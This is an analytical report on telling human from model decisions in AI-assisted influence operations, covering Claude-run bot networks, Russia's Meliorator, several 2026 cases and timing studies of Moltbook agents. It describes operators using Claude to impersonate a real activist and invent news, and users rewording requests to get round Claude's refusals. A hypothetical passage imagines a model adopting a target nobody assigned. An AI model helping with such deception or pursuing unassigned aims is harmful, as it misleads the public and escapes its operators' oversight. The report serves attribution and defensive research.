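The timing entry depends on Anthropic's statement that Claude decided "when" the bot accounts would comment, like or share, where "when" can mean at what time or in which cases. Anthropic's more detailed description, that Claude determined whether accounts should act on specific posts, fits the second meaning. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Claude decided "how and when" accounts should engage, which sounds more like the first. Neither source describes Claude setting the hour, which a timer could have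 done.

The single word in the message row also simplifies how decisions about messages were divided. The Hacker News reported that the accounts had instructions to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. If the operator wrote that rule, a person chose the tactic, while Claude had to recognise each accusation and compose the reply.

On this evidence, the level of delegation is at least two, for message and engagement. It would be three if turning down posts counts as choosing targets, and four if judging images also counts as review. Two is the safer figure because it is unknown who supplied the posts and who judged whether a campaign was working, which are the largest parts of those other rows.

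### "Orchestrator" and "semi-autonomously"

Anthropic wrote that Claude "was used as an orchestrator", but also that users were starting to use models to "semi-autonomously orchestrate complex abuse systems". In the second phrase, people do the orchestrating, using the model as a tool. The summary doesn't define "semi-autonomously". It could mean that Claude made some kinds of decision alone, that a person approved each decision, or that the system ran unattended between adjustments. Each reading would give a different decision table.

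Claude certainly chose actions for individual accounts, but orchestration also requires coordination, and it is unproven that Claude coordinated the accounts as a group. It could keep one account quiet because three others had already answered the same person, for example, only if it could see what those accounts had done. If each prompt contained one persona and one post, Claude made each choice separately, and any coordination came from the software around it. The researchers' description somewhat supports this second possibility, since they credit the "programmatic framework" with standardising the operation and tracking its accounts together.

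A single label can also understate the AI's role. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, an automated classification of *Incident 1054* lists a human as the main cause and the act as intentional. That is right for the goal row, but a reader who saw only the label would not learn that Claude had made any choices.

### How the logs could show discretion

A model has discretion over an action if the action depends on how the model interprets the situation and takes effect without anyone else's approval. An investigator can test for this if the developer has kept the logs, though some of the evidence has to come from the platform.

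One test is whether Claude's choices vary with context in ways that the persona file doesn't determine. If Ilse's account liked every post that praised the terminal and ignored all others, a few lines of code could have replaced Claude. An investigator can write the simplest rule that the persona and the client's objective suggest, then count how often it predicts what Claude chose. A poor prediction could reflect randomness rather than discretion, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. So the investigator should also rerun the saved prompts, without posting anything, and count how often the answer stays the same.

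Suppose, using invented figures, that the simple rule predicts 60% of a thousand choices and Claude repeats 90% of them on a second run. Chance can't explain the gap, because Claude's choices depend consistently on something the rule leaves out. If the rule also predicted 90%, the persona file would account for almost all of Claude's consistent behaviour. If both figures were around 60%, the test would show very little.

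The result also depends on how good the rule is. An operator may have written a much more elaborate rule into the prompt, and later operations kept many such rules in standing instructions. An investigator has to read those instructions before attributing a clever choice to the model.

It also matters whether anyone approved the actions, since a choice that needs a person's approval is only a recommendation. A developer's log may end when Claude returns its answer, so the investigator needs the platform's record of what the account did next. If the account carried out every answer, including the occasional absurd one, probably nobody was checking. If some answers never appeared, or appeared in different words, something was filtering them, which might be a person or code that limits how often an account comments. Approval can also be nominal, as when someone accepts 500 suggestions in ten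 minutes, too quickly to consider each one.

An investigator can also send the same saved prompts to a different model and compare the answers, allowing for how much each model varies from run to run. If one model comments on four posts in ten and the other on one in ten, the choice depends on the model and not just on the file. Agreement is harder to interpret. The prompt may leave no room for choice, or both models may have responded to the context in the same way, for example by not praising a container terminal under a funeral notice. An operator can run this test by accident by upgrading to a newer model halfway through a campaign, but the comparison is unreliable if the prompts changed at the same time.

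Neither Anthropic's summary nor The Hacker News reports a test of this kind on the bot network. Anthropic has since measured something similar in programming. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

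The bot network seems to have had a similar division, with people setting the clients' aims and Claude choosing the likes and replies. But the study's method would need changes before it could measure such a network. The study covered only interactive sessions, whereas a bot network would normally call a model automatically. It also used a model to interpret the transcripts, and a transcript can't show a decision made elsewhere, such as deleting a reply before it went out.

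### What Anthropic did not publish

Several facts that would settle the open entries in the table are missing from both Anthropic's summary and The Hacker News's account of the longer report:

- how often a person reviewed, changed or overrode Claude's choices
- who or what selected the posts that Claude assessed
- how many of Claude's answers were likes, shares, comments or decisions to ignore
- how many of those answers the accounts carried out
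- how long the operation ran, and whether it continued with another model after the ban

The share of Claude's choices that people overrode would be the most useful of these. Claude was closer to an adviser if the operator rejected one suggestion in three, but if the operator rejected only one in ten thousand, the engagement decisions can be attributed to Claude with little qualification.

Anthropic published a breakdown of the work done by AI and by people for a hacking campaign it reported in November 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025), AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations and people did the rest. A comparable figure for the bot network would help, but it would not show who made the decisions. A person might spend ten minutes choosing which politician to attack and leave ten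 thousand likes to the model. The human share of the work would then be tiny, even though the rest of the work followed from that person's choice.

Anthropic's report gave outsiders little to check. Cyber Security News reported that SecurityBreak, a security research blog, had criticised it for giving no specific indicators of compromise (IOCs), such as domain names. SecurityBreak's post, *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), was about the whole report, including its malware cases, but the omission affects attribution too. With a list of the account names, researchers could have looked up what the bots posted and who answered them.

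It is unclear how typical the network was. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 case studies were "representative of broader patterns", but it had chosen them to illustrate emerging trends.

### Meliorator: similar files, different decisions

Storing personas as structured data doesn't show that a model is making choices. Meliorator, a Russian program for running bot accounts, also used JSON files to control its personas, but automated scenarios governed what the accounts did. The main technical source on Meliorator is the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity*, an advisory issued on 9 July 2024 with the US Cyber National Mission Force and Dutch and Canadian agencies.

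RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had access to the Meliorator software as early as 2022, and its affiliates used it to run accounts on X. The affiliates worked through a control panel called Brigadir, which had tabs for "souls" and "thoughts". A soul was a false identity. The user selected some of its characteristics, and the software filled in the rest, including location, politics and biography. A thought was an automated scenario or action, such as liking, sharing or commenting, that the software could carry out for one soul or a group. A back-end component named Taras held the persona files and ran the automation.

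Meliorator gave each account one of three permanent roles. Some accounts had full profiles and spread most of the propaganda. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked content already in circulation. The third group used data collected from websites to look like real people, built up followers, and amplified what other accounts had shared. So if a near-empty account liked a post, it was most likely because someone had created the account to like posts. In the Claude network, by contrast, an account's action could change from one post to the next.

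The two operations also differed in how they handled conversation. Meliorator could answer direct messages, but according to the advisory it generally avoided doing so because it would have required real-time responses. A fixed scenario is poorly suited to unexpected questions from strangers. The operator of the Claude network had prepared for accounts to be challenged and had a model available to write the replies.

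The advisory places the framework for the scenarios in Meliorator's code, in separate files that a parent file calls. That supports fixed code for the engagement row, although the advisory does not use the word "prewritten". The message row is less certain because the advisory says the software could formulate messages, including their topic and framing, to suit a type of bot, but does not identify a language model that wrote them. The clearest use of AI was in making profile photographs. Meliorator's level of delegation is therefore zero, or one if a language model wrote some of the posts, even though the US government described the software as "AI-enhanced".

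In a statement on the same day, the Justice Department also said that people controlled the accounts. It said the operators had used elements of AI to help create the profiles, which they then used to promote messages. One account, supposedly belonging to a man in Minneapolis, posted a video of President Putin claiming that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania had been gifts from Russian forces. Other accounts replied to candidates for US federal office while posing as residents of their districts, according to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*.

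The evidence about the operator was far better than in the Claude case. The Justice Department said that a deputy editor-in-chief of RT had led the software's development, and that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later created an organisation that used it. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* describes how the FBI checked a tip from another US agency. X supplied the email addresses behind suspect accounts, and many of the addresses used domains registered to a fake person. The FBI traced a linked Google account through a series of recovery addresses to an RT employee's phone number. American authorities searched 968 accounts on X. The FBI's affidavit contained almost no information about the accounts' reach, though Talking Points Memo noted that one had 23 followers.

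Investigators could learn a lot about how Meliorator's accounts would behave by reading its code. They would have learned much less from the Claude network's code, because that network used a model to choose its accounts' actions.

### What "tens of thousands" counts

Anthropic reported that the operation "engaged with tens of thousands of authentic social media accounts" and that none of its content went viral. The first claim describes what the bots did, not how large an audience they reached or how real people responded. For example, a bot that likes a stranger's photograph has engaged with an authentic account even if the stranger never notices.

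The number is also small when divided among the bots. If 100 accounts made contact with 20,000 people, each bot reached an average of 200, which would take under three weeks at ten likes a day. For 90,000 people, each bot would have to reach 900, which would take three months at the same rate. The bots could have made all of this contact without receiving a single reply.

Anthropic does not explain in its summary how it counted. It may have counted the different users whose posts appeared in Claude's prompts. That would include users Claude decided to ignore, unless Anthropic removed them, and users for whom the software never carried out Claude's answer. Data from X and Facebook might have corrected the count, but Anthropic mentions none in the summary.

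The count could also understate exposure. Thousands of people may see a comment under a popular post without reacting to it, and they would not be among the accounts the bots had engaged with. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of people who saw the operation's messages.

Some later summaries understated what Anthropic had claimed. The AI Incident Database says that Anthropic could not confirm "downstream deployment" of the misuse it described. Anthropic said that only about the three other cases in its summary (stolen passwords, recruitment fraud and malware). It was confident that the bots in the network had acted on real platforms.

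The summary does not assign the network a Breakout Scale category. Activity on two platforms with no known spread beyond the operation's own accounts would put it in Category Two, the same as Spamouflage in 2024. Anthropic argued that operations built on slow, long-term relationships need a different kind of assessment, but it published no figures showing whether any had formed.

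## Telling automation from decision: scripts, instruction files and shared agents

An operation can run for weeks with little human typing and still leave the model very little to decide. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes four influence operations that needed very different amounts of human attention. In Kenya, a person asked for each batch of posts. In Bangladesh, a script sent the requests. An operation linked to the United Arab Emirates reused one instruction file in hundreds of sessions, and a network aligned with an Iranian opposition group shared an agent with long-term memory. The GTG ("Generative Threat Group") numbers below are Anthropic's labels for the groups behind its cases.

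Counting the prompts that people typed would be a poor way to rank these operations by autonomy. Suppose one person types "write a post praising the minister" fifty times, and another writes a script that sends the same prompt fifty times. The second person types far less, but the model has the same choices to make in both cases. A prompt count doesn't measure how much people's instructions left the model to decide or how long those instructions stayed in force.

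News coverage can add to the confusion. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) relayed Anthropic's observation that humans were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. That observation was about cyberattacks and may not hold for the influence operations in the same report.

### Kenya: a person behind every batch (GTG-54004)

The Kenyan posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an electricity price increase, and claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude returned 50 posts. Often the operator had already drafted 50 topics and tweets, and asked Claude to refine them and make them sound more human. Claude's part in the message row therefore ranged from writing posts to editing them.

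The same person used an identical template to advertise Kenyan retail brands. One job turned a promotional announcement into tweets that looked spontaneous, with a link in every fifth tweet. The word-for-word reuse suggests that somebody saved the template and pasted it in again, which makes it a simple kind of standing instruction. Because the procedure was the same for political and retail work, it is unlikely that Claude devised it for the political campaign.

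In several sessions, Claude packaged the posts with a button for copying them all. Posting software would not need one, so a person probably pasted the posts into accounts or passed them to others who did. The publication row therefore lists a human, with some doubt. Anthropic does not report who chose the posting times. The level of delegation is one, because Claude decided only the wording.

### Bangladesh: a script and a calendar (GTG-54006)

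One person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, made up news favouring the Awami League, a party that lost power after an uprising in 2024. The person had written or obtained a script that called Claude through the API. Each batch of output contained 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Other software converted the output to audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube. Anthropic says in one passage that the person scheduled them a month ahead, and in another that they were queued months ahead.

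Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which equals exactly 100 batches in the fixed format, though it may have counted the batches and multiplied. The person rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so an even split would give each account three or four batches. An investigator who saw only the accounts might have guessed that 29 people were involved.

Anthropic writes that, once set up, the operation "ran semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight". The word "semi-autonomously" was ambiguous when Anthropic used it about the 2025 bot network, but here the rest of the sentence makes it clear. It describes the whole assembly of scripts, storage folders and model, which needed little attention after one person had built it. The description is fair in that sense, but it doesn't imply that the system decided what the operation would do.

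In the decision table, the timing counts as a person's decision because a person wrote the schedule into code. Claude could not make a video go out earlier or later. An investigator can test for this by asking what else would have changed if the model had answered differently. If Claude had written a dull story instead of a lurid one, the video would still have gone out at the same hour. In the 2025 network, by contrast, Claude's answer determined whether an account commented.

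The script's author could have built it to carry out a model's choice instead. Suppose that every morning it had sent Claude a list of finished videos, prompted it to choose which to publish and when, and acted on the reply. Claude would then belong in the timing row, even though code still did the uploading. The two versions might look identical on YouTube, but only this version's prompts would include a request for a publishing time.

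Claude contributed more to the message row here than in Kenya. The program supplied emotionally charged topics, and the person's notes asked for stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow. Claude then wrote detailed accounts of events that had not happened. The level of delegation is still one, because inventing an event and polishing a sentence both fall under the message row. The person clearly intended to deceive, since the program was called "fake_news_3.py" and the person wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

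A video that has waited in a queue for a month can't respond to that morning's news, so a same-day response would suggest that a person had intervened or that other software was at work. According to the person's notes, the output was also meant for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic describes no schedule for those, so the timing and publication rows are marked as fixed code for the queued YouTube videos and as unknown for the rest. The YouTube schedule ran through an outside service that programmers use to run code automatically. That service may have records of when somebody changed the schedule, which neither Anthropic nor YouTube would have.

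### The UAE-linked operation: one mission, hundreds of sessions (GTG-84002)

Anthropic linked this operation with high confidence to officials of the UAE government. A single user maintained a Claude-based AI character called "Deadshot" on a private platform. A master doctrine file in its setup described the mission as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The Muslim Brotherhood is an Islamist movement that the UAE has banned. Claude received this mission in hundreds of sessions.

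The doctrine file shows that a person had chosen the Brotherhood as the enemy earlier, and the software repeated that choice at the start of each session. An investigator who read only the user's latest messages could wrongly conclude that Claude had made the choice, because the user might mention a news event without naming the Brotherhood and still receive a brief that blamed it. Hundreds of sessions with the same mission are evidence of one human decision that stayed in force, rather than hundreds of decisions by Claude.

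AFP's *Detected UAE-Linked Campaign To Influence Sudan Conflict Narratives* described the operation as focused on an AI persona "guided by a doctrine". That is close to Anthropic's wording, but a reader could come away thinking that Deadshot was in charge. Anthropic's own account has one person managing five lines of work at once:

- a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one
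- speeches for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council
- files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists
- dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan's civil war

The speeches show why an investigator needs the instructions as well as the text. The operation's restrictions kept any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. From the finished speeches alone, an investigator could not tell whether the operator, Claude or the speaker had left the country out, or whether anyone had thought of including it. Because of the restriction, a human belongs in the message row for that omission, although Claude drafted the text itself.

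Other rows are harder to fill. The doctrine file named the Brotherhood, so a human chose the main target, but Anthropic does not say whether the user listed the 18 politicians or asked Claude to find them. On 4 June 2026, a group of X accounts posted near-identical graphics under one hashtag. The posts were coordinated, but a person with a list, a timer or an agent could each have produced them, so the engagement and timing row stays blank.

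Publication is uncertain for a different reason. Anthropic refers in its list of general trends to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its description of the case it says only that the operator intended two people to deliver the speeches, and that it could not confirm whether any testimony reached its audience. AFP reported the second, more cautious version, which is safer to use. If the speeches went ahead, people gave them, and each speaker could have refused.

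### The MEK-aligned network: a committee and a conversation (GTG-84006)

Anthropic linked a network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group in exile, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). Members of the network used a shared agent platform named "Viktor", where each workspace had memory files that carried over between sessions. Members added lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, and one of them loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse.

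These files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. This operation would look like the most autonomous of the four if measured by the number of human prompts, but it also had the most elaborate human supervision. Content correctors passed material to managers, and a dedicated committee approved it.

The network used the agent for two different kinds of work, and the committee's approval doesn't establish who made the decisions in both. One was publishing, which included Persian articles, Instagram posts, and videos in which AI-generated figures, made to look like ordinary Iranians, promoted the NCRI's political programme. An automated pipeline coordinated the Instagram accounts' posting schedules. On this evidence, people decided what to publish and reviewed it, while code probably handled the timing. Claude wrote or adapted the material under rules that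 people had put in the memory files.

The other was conversation. Members of the network cloned a real activist's Telegram account and told the agent, in Persian, that it was now the activist. They had it read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved.

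No set of rules could have anticipated everything these contacts might write. In an invented example, an old friend asks the activist whether he remembers a teacher they both disliked, then says he himself has stopped going to demonstrations. The instructions specify the activist's identity and the cause the agent is supposed to serve, but they don't contain an answer about the teacher. The agent has to decide whether to joke, change the subject or ask why the friend stopped going, and each choice could lead the conversation somewhere different.

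A committee could hardly have approved every reply in a live exchange, but one person could have, and Anthropic's phrase "AI-assisted account" is consistent with someone reading each reply before sending it. The evidence therefore shows that Claude composed replies, but not that it could send them without approval. The agent's log of tool calls might settle this. If the log contains a call that sent a message to Telegram with no human step in between, Claude belongs in the publication row. If it contains only text returned to a screen, a person probably copied it into Telegram.

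It is also hard to tell whether people or Claude chose the targets. People chose which activist to imitate, and his existing contacts became the audience. The network also analysed roughly 51,944 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. If operators then approached the people Claude had described as persuadable, both the operators and Claude helped choose the targets. Anthropic doesn't report how anyone used the profiles.

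The impersonating accounts once sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same moment. That looks more like a broadcast arranged by a person or by code than 30 separate choices within conversations. But an agent with access to the accounts could also have sent it, so the timing alone doesn't prove that a person or code arranged the broadcast.

### Who wrote and edited the instructions

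In three of these operations, people exercised much of their control through text written before the session began. Model developers are well placed to find that text, because a model can only follow instructions it receives. Each time the operator's software loads a doctrine file or part of a memory file, the developer's service receives a copy. If the developer keeps those copies, an investigator can compare them and date the changes.

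Dated changes to an instruction file are good evidence that somebody is steering the operation. Suppose a file stays the same for six weeks, then gains a paragraph about electricity prices the morning after a minister announces an increase. Somebody was following the news and redirecting the operation, even if nobody typed a prompt that day. Copies of the file can't show who made the edit, which may have happened on a private computer.

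In a case from the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user used Claude to produce material for a local radio station. Anthropic concluded from reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning had taken place offline, before anyone prompted Claude. In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, the person running a Russian espionage operation stepped in mainly to change the "skills", files that set out how an agent should do a particular job. Someone who edits such a file once a week can have more control over an operation than an employee who prompts the agent all day.

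A model can also write standing instructions. For three accounts tied to Iranian state propaganda bodies, Claude wrote operating manuals, systems of personas and schemes for timing the amplification of posts. If an operator adopts such a timing scheme unchanged, the engagement and timing row should record that a model proposed it and a human adopted it. The human is clearly responsible for adopting it, but recording only "human" would hide where the idea came from.

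Authorship can be even harder to establish in an agent's memory, because some agents can write notes for their own later use. A line such as "this contact likes to talk about football" could come from a person or from the agent's summary of an earlier chat, and it would affect later conversations in the same way. Investigators need to know who added each line. Anthropic says people updated Viktor's files and doesn't mention any entries by the agent.

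Shared instructions also separate the people who set policy from those who carry it out. According to Anthropic, the people producing content in some of the operations never needed to coordinate or even know who the others were. Two accounts with the same unusual list of banned words probably got it from a common source. That is evidence about who directs the work, but it doesn't show that the account holders ever spoke, or that either could explain why a word was on the list.

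### Who could stop a post, and whether the model strayed

Every operator in these cases could have shut down the whole system, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone could stop a single item before it went out. The MEK-aligned network's committee could, and in Kenya whoever pasted the posts could leave some out. The person in Bangladesh could presumably have deleted a video while it waited in the queue, but Anthropic reports no sign that anyone there checked the videos.

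If people could stop publication but never did, that is only weak evidence that they reviewed the output. The model may not have reviewed it either, because sometimes nobody does. For the MEK-aligned network, rejected drafts or corrections that members sent back to the agent would show how carefully the committee reviewed the material. Anthropic confirms that the approval process existed but does not say how much material the committee rejected, or what share of the network's output went through the process.

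Comparing the model's output with its instructions can show whether it ever acted independently of them. Most differences will have ordinary explanations. If an instruction file bans a word that then appears in an article, the model has probably made a mistake. If the instructions don't cover a point and the model decides it, the model has made a choice within limits that somebody else set, as it did in the Telegram conversations.

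It would take much more to show that a model was directing an operation. Suppose Deadshot had begun compiling files on a shipping company that its instructions never mentioned, and had returned to the subject session after session without being asked. An investigator would then need to find out whether the user had noticed. If the user had read the files and asked for more, the user would have adopted the new target. If nobody had noticed, the model would have made the decision to target the company. Anthropic reports no such behavior in any of the four cases, but it also doesn't say that it looked for any, so the absence from the report is only modest evidence that none occurred.

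### Refusals as evidence of intent

Anthropic mentions no refusals in describing these four operations, but it does in two other cases in the report. One involved a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. Claude refused some of the user's requests in full or in part, including after it identified a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation. The user negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

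The second is the case from the Central African Republic, where the Russian-speaking user had Claude write criteria for scoring radio staff's articles and later asked it which employees to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was weighted by politics, the user gave the criteria neutral names but kept the scoring. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants, in order to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to a version based on anonymous sources.

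A first request can be careless or ambiguous. Once the model's reply contains an objection, the person who writes the next message knows what the objection is. If that person changes the wording but not the purpose, they probably understood the purpose and wanted it. The scoring episode is the clearest example, because only the labels changed. The request about militants is less clear, because the user kept the story but dropped the names, and without names the security forces would have had nobody in particular to pursue.

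Warnings that a user overrides can be just as useful. In one of Anthropic's Russian state-media cases, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A reader of the published article might have blamed the model for the false certainty, since language models often state things too confidently. The log records the user's instruction, so a human belongs in the message row for that decision.

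Investigators should treat a reworded request as evidence of bad intent only if the purpose was harmful and stayed the same, because people often rephrase harmless requests that a model has refused by mistake. Software can also resend a refused request automatically. The retry then reflects an earlier decision by the software's author, who may not have had any particular refusal in mind.

A refusal is a choice by the model and can alter what an operation publishes. It doesn't raise the level of delegation, because the operator never left that choice to the model and in these cases tried to get round the refusal. After a refusal, the person has to decide whether to stop, reword the request or go elsewhere, as the user planning the campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently did. Each of these responses is better evidence of human intent than a long run of requests that the model fulfilled.

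### The four cases side by side

The table below splits the MEK-aligned network in two because the network left different decisions to the agent in publishing than in conversations. The Kenya and Bangladesh operations have the same level of delegation, even though one needed a person for every batch and the other hardly needed anyone. Only the operation with the most human supervisors has a column that might rise well above level one. Anthropic rated none of the four operations above Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

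| | Kenya | Bangladesh | UAE-linked | MEK-aligned: publishing | MEK-aligned: conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human input while running | A request for each batch | Very little | Topics, on top of the doctrine file | Approval and corrections; no direction needed in each session | Unknown |
| Goal | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Target | Human | Human | Human for the Brotherhood; unknown for some individuals | Probably human | Human for the activist; unknown for which contacts to pursue |
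| Message | Human for talking points and many drafts; Claude for wording | Human for party line and topics; Claude for the stories | Human for doctrine and omissions; Claude for drafts | Human for rules and sources; Claude for drafts | Human for identity and cause; Claude for the content of replies |
| Engagement and timing | Unknown | Fixed code on YouTube; unknown for livestreams | Unknown | Probably fixed code on Instagram | Unknown; possibly Claude |
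| Publication | Probably human | Fixed code on YouTube; unknown for livestreams | Human for any speeches; unknown for posts | Human, where the committee's approval applied | Unknown |
| Review | Unknown | Little or none reported | Unknown | Human | Unknown |
| Level of delegation | One | One | At least one | One | At least one; three if Claude also chose when to reply and sent its replies unapproved |

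## Evidence visible without the logs: timing, text and fake error messages

Without an operator's prompts or instruction files, outside researchers have to rely on what an account published, when it published, and which other accounts behaved similarly. These public traces often show that software was used. They are much weaker evidence of whether a person or a model made the decisions, and some are easy to fake.

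### Measuring how regular an account is

A timer publishes at even intervals, while people post irregularly because they sleep, eat and forget. Researchers can measure the difference with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from the average. Dividing by the mean lets researchers compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts weekly.

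Suppose an account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours between posts. The mean is 4.05 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.11 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.03. Another account leaves gaps of 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 3.3 hours. It posts about as often, with a mean gap of 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.8 hours and the CoV is about 1.19.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) applied this measure to Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Moltbook raises the same attribution problem as an influence operation, because a person can tell an agent exactly what to post or leave it to run by itself. Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Most agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post on this schedule, and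 that a person prompting it would disrupt the pattern.

Li could calculate a CoV for only 9,838 authors, because the other 82% had published fewer than five posts. Of those 9,838, Li called the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1.0 human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

Li used these labels to argue that people were behind much of what had made Moltbook famous. The press had reported agents claiming to be conscious, founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. Li looked for the earliest post on each of six such themes, found that none came from an account with clearly regular timing, and attributed four of the themes to people. For three of those four, the account that posted first had a CoV above 1.0. The account behind the first anti-human post had a CoV of 0.88, so for that theme Li relied on a sevenfold fall in such posts after the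 site had been offline. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether irregular timing indicates a human.

### The shutdown as a test

Li had no posts known to come from people or from unattended agents, so could not check the labels directly. The closest thing to a test was an outage. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and reset every agent's login token. When it reopened, 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that human-operated agents had returned first.

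But every agent needed a human to log it back in. A quick return shows that an agent had an attentive owner, who may have restored the login and then left the agent alone. Li also writes elsewhere that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators re-engaged, the opposite of the result meant to validate the method. The 36.9% also doesn't match the 54.8% in the main classification. The length of the outage is uncertain too, because the start and end times in the methods section are almost 68 hours apart, while a start on 1 February, the date in Li's introduction, would fit the shorter figure.

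The outage may also have distorted the measure. Li describes excluding gaps of under a second from the calculation but doesn't mention excluding the outage. If it was included, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for 14 days, except during the 44-hour outage, would have a CoV of about 1.02, and Li would have classed it as human-influenced. The same error would undermine the test, because accounts active both before and after the outage would tend to look irregular whoever ran them.

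Some of Li's other figures fit this explanation. In three-day windows after the restart, which exclude the outage, 47.9% and later 39.3% of authors counted as autonomous. But short windows can also hide irregularity, so the outage may not account for the whole difference. When Li extended an earlier ten-day version of the study to 14 days, some authors who had looked regular no longer did.

Li also checked whether the timing of posts was related to their content, such as promotional language, phrases reporting a finished task, or strained references to being an AI. Li found no significant association, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). Li concluded that timing and content reflect different kinds of human influence, but one or both may not reflect human influence at all. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from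 AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

### What a rhythm can and can't show

Even with the calculation corrected, CoV would not separate human decisions from a model's. The table gives the CoV for five invented accounts.

| How the account works | Who or what determines the timing | CoV |
|---|---|---|
| A timer publishes a person's queued posts every four hours | A person, through fixed code | 0 |
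| A person posts by hand once a day, always between 7 and 8 pm | A person | Below 0.05 |
| Software wakes an agent every 30 minutes, and the model decides to post one time in ten, in no particular pattern | Fixed code and the model | About 0.95 |
| An agent reads a busy feed and decides separately whether to answer each post | The model and the other users | About 1 |
| Software wakes an agent every four hours, and it publishes three posts a minute apart | Fixed code, and perhaps the model | About 1.4 |

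Li's rule would label the two human accounts autonomous and the last agent human-influenced. The queue of YouTube videos in Bangladesh would also look autonomous, although a person had set its schedule. Regular timing is evidence of a schedule, and people and models can both use one.

If the 30-minute agent posts at random on a fraction *p* of its wake-ups, the CoV is √(1 − *p*). The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of them. A low CoV therefore suggests that the model hardly ever decided to stay silent, so it is poor evidence that the model was deciding when to post.

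Later studies of Moltbook found many irregular accounts that were plainly automated. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed the site for 40 days and calculated the CoV of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end. They classed 99 of them as irregular. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Irregular timing therefore can't be treated as a sign of a human, although the comparison with Li isn't exact, because they included comments, used a lower threshold of 0.7 and looked only at the most active accounts. They also describe a default heartbeat of 30 minutes, whereas Li assumed at least four hours.

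Responding to Li in *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts that regular posting around the clock for a week is good evidence of automation, but argues that irregular posting doesn't prove a human wrote anything. An agent may run early because someone mentions it, retry after hitting a request limit, or stop posting because its owner closes a laptop.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used different timing rules and flagged 942 agents, or 8.8% of its sample, as potentially human-controlled, compared with Li's 54.8%. An agent had to meet at least three of four conditions: few posts between midnight and 8 am US Eastern time, a silence of more than 12 hours, very uneven hourly activity, and almost all its posts at weekends. The samples differ, but a sixfold gap suggests that both figures depend heavily on the rule. The overnight condition also works badly for people outside the Americas;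 in Singapore, for example, those hours run from 1 pm to 9 pm.

*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's measure for a more modest purpose. It treats regular timing, along with signs of formulaic text, as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior", which is about as much as timing alone can support.

### Speed, coordination and public instructions

Very fast posting is better evidence of software than posting at regular intervals. One Moltbook account that Lewis studied, eudaemon_0, published 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each over 700 characters long, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart. Such patterns rule out a person submitting each comment by hand. Lewis concludes that they also rule out a human puppeteer, but someone could still have requested a batch of comments on a chosen subject and had code post them together.

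Timing can also link accounts to one another. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all the comments in Li's initial dataset. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. The accounts took an average of about 12 minutes to reach a new post, so repeated gaps this short suggest a common script rather than fast automated accounts arriving together by chance. Li inferred that one person controlled all four, but acknowledges that a single operator doesn't fit especially well with their comments, which were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. Even if one person did run the script, the person, the code or a model could have chosen which posts to answer.

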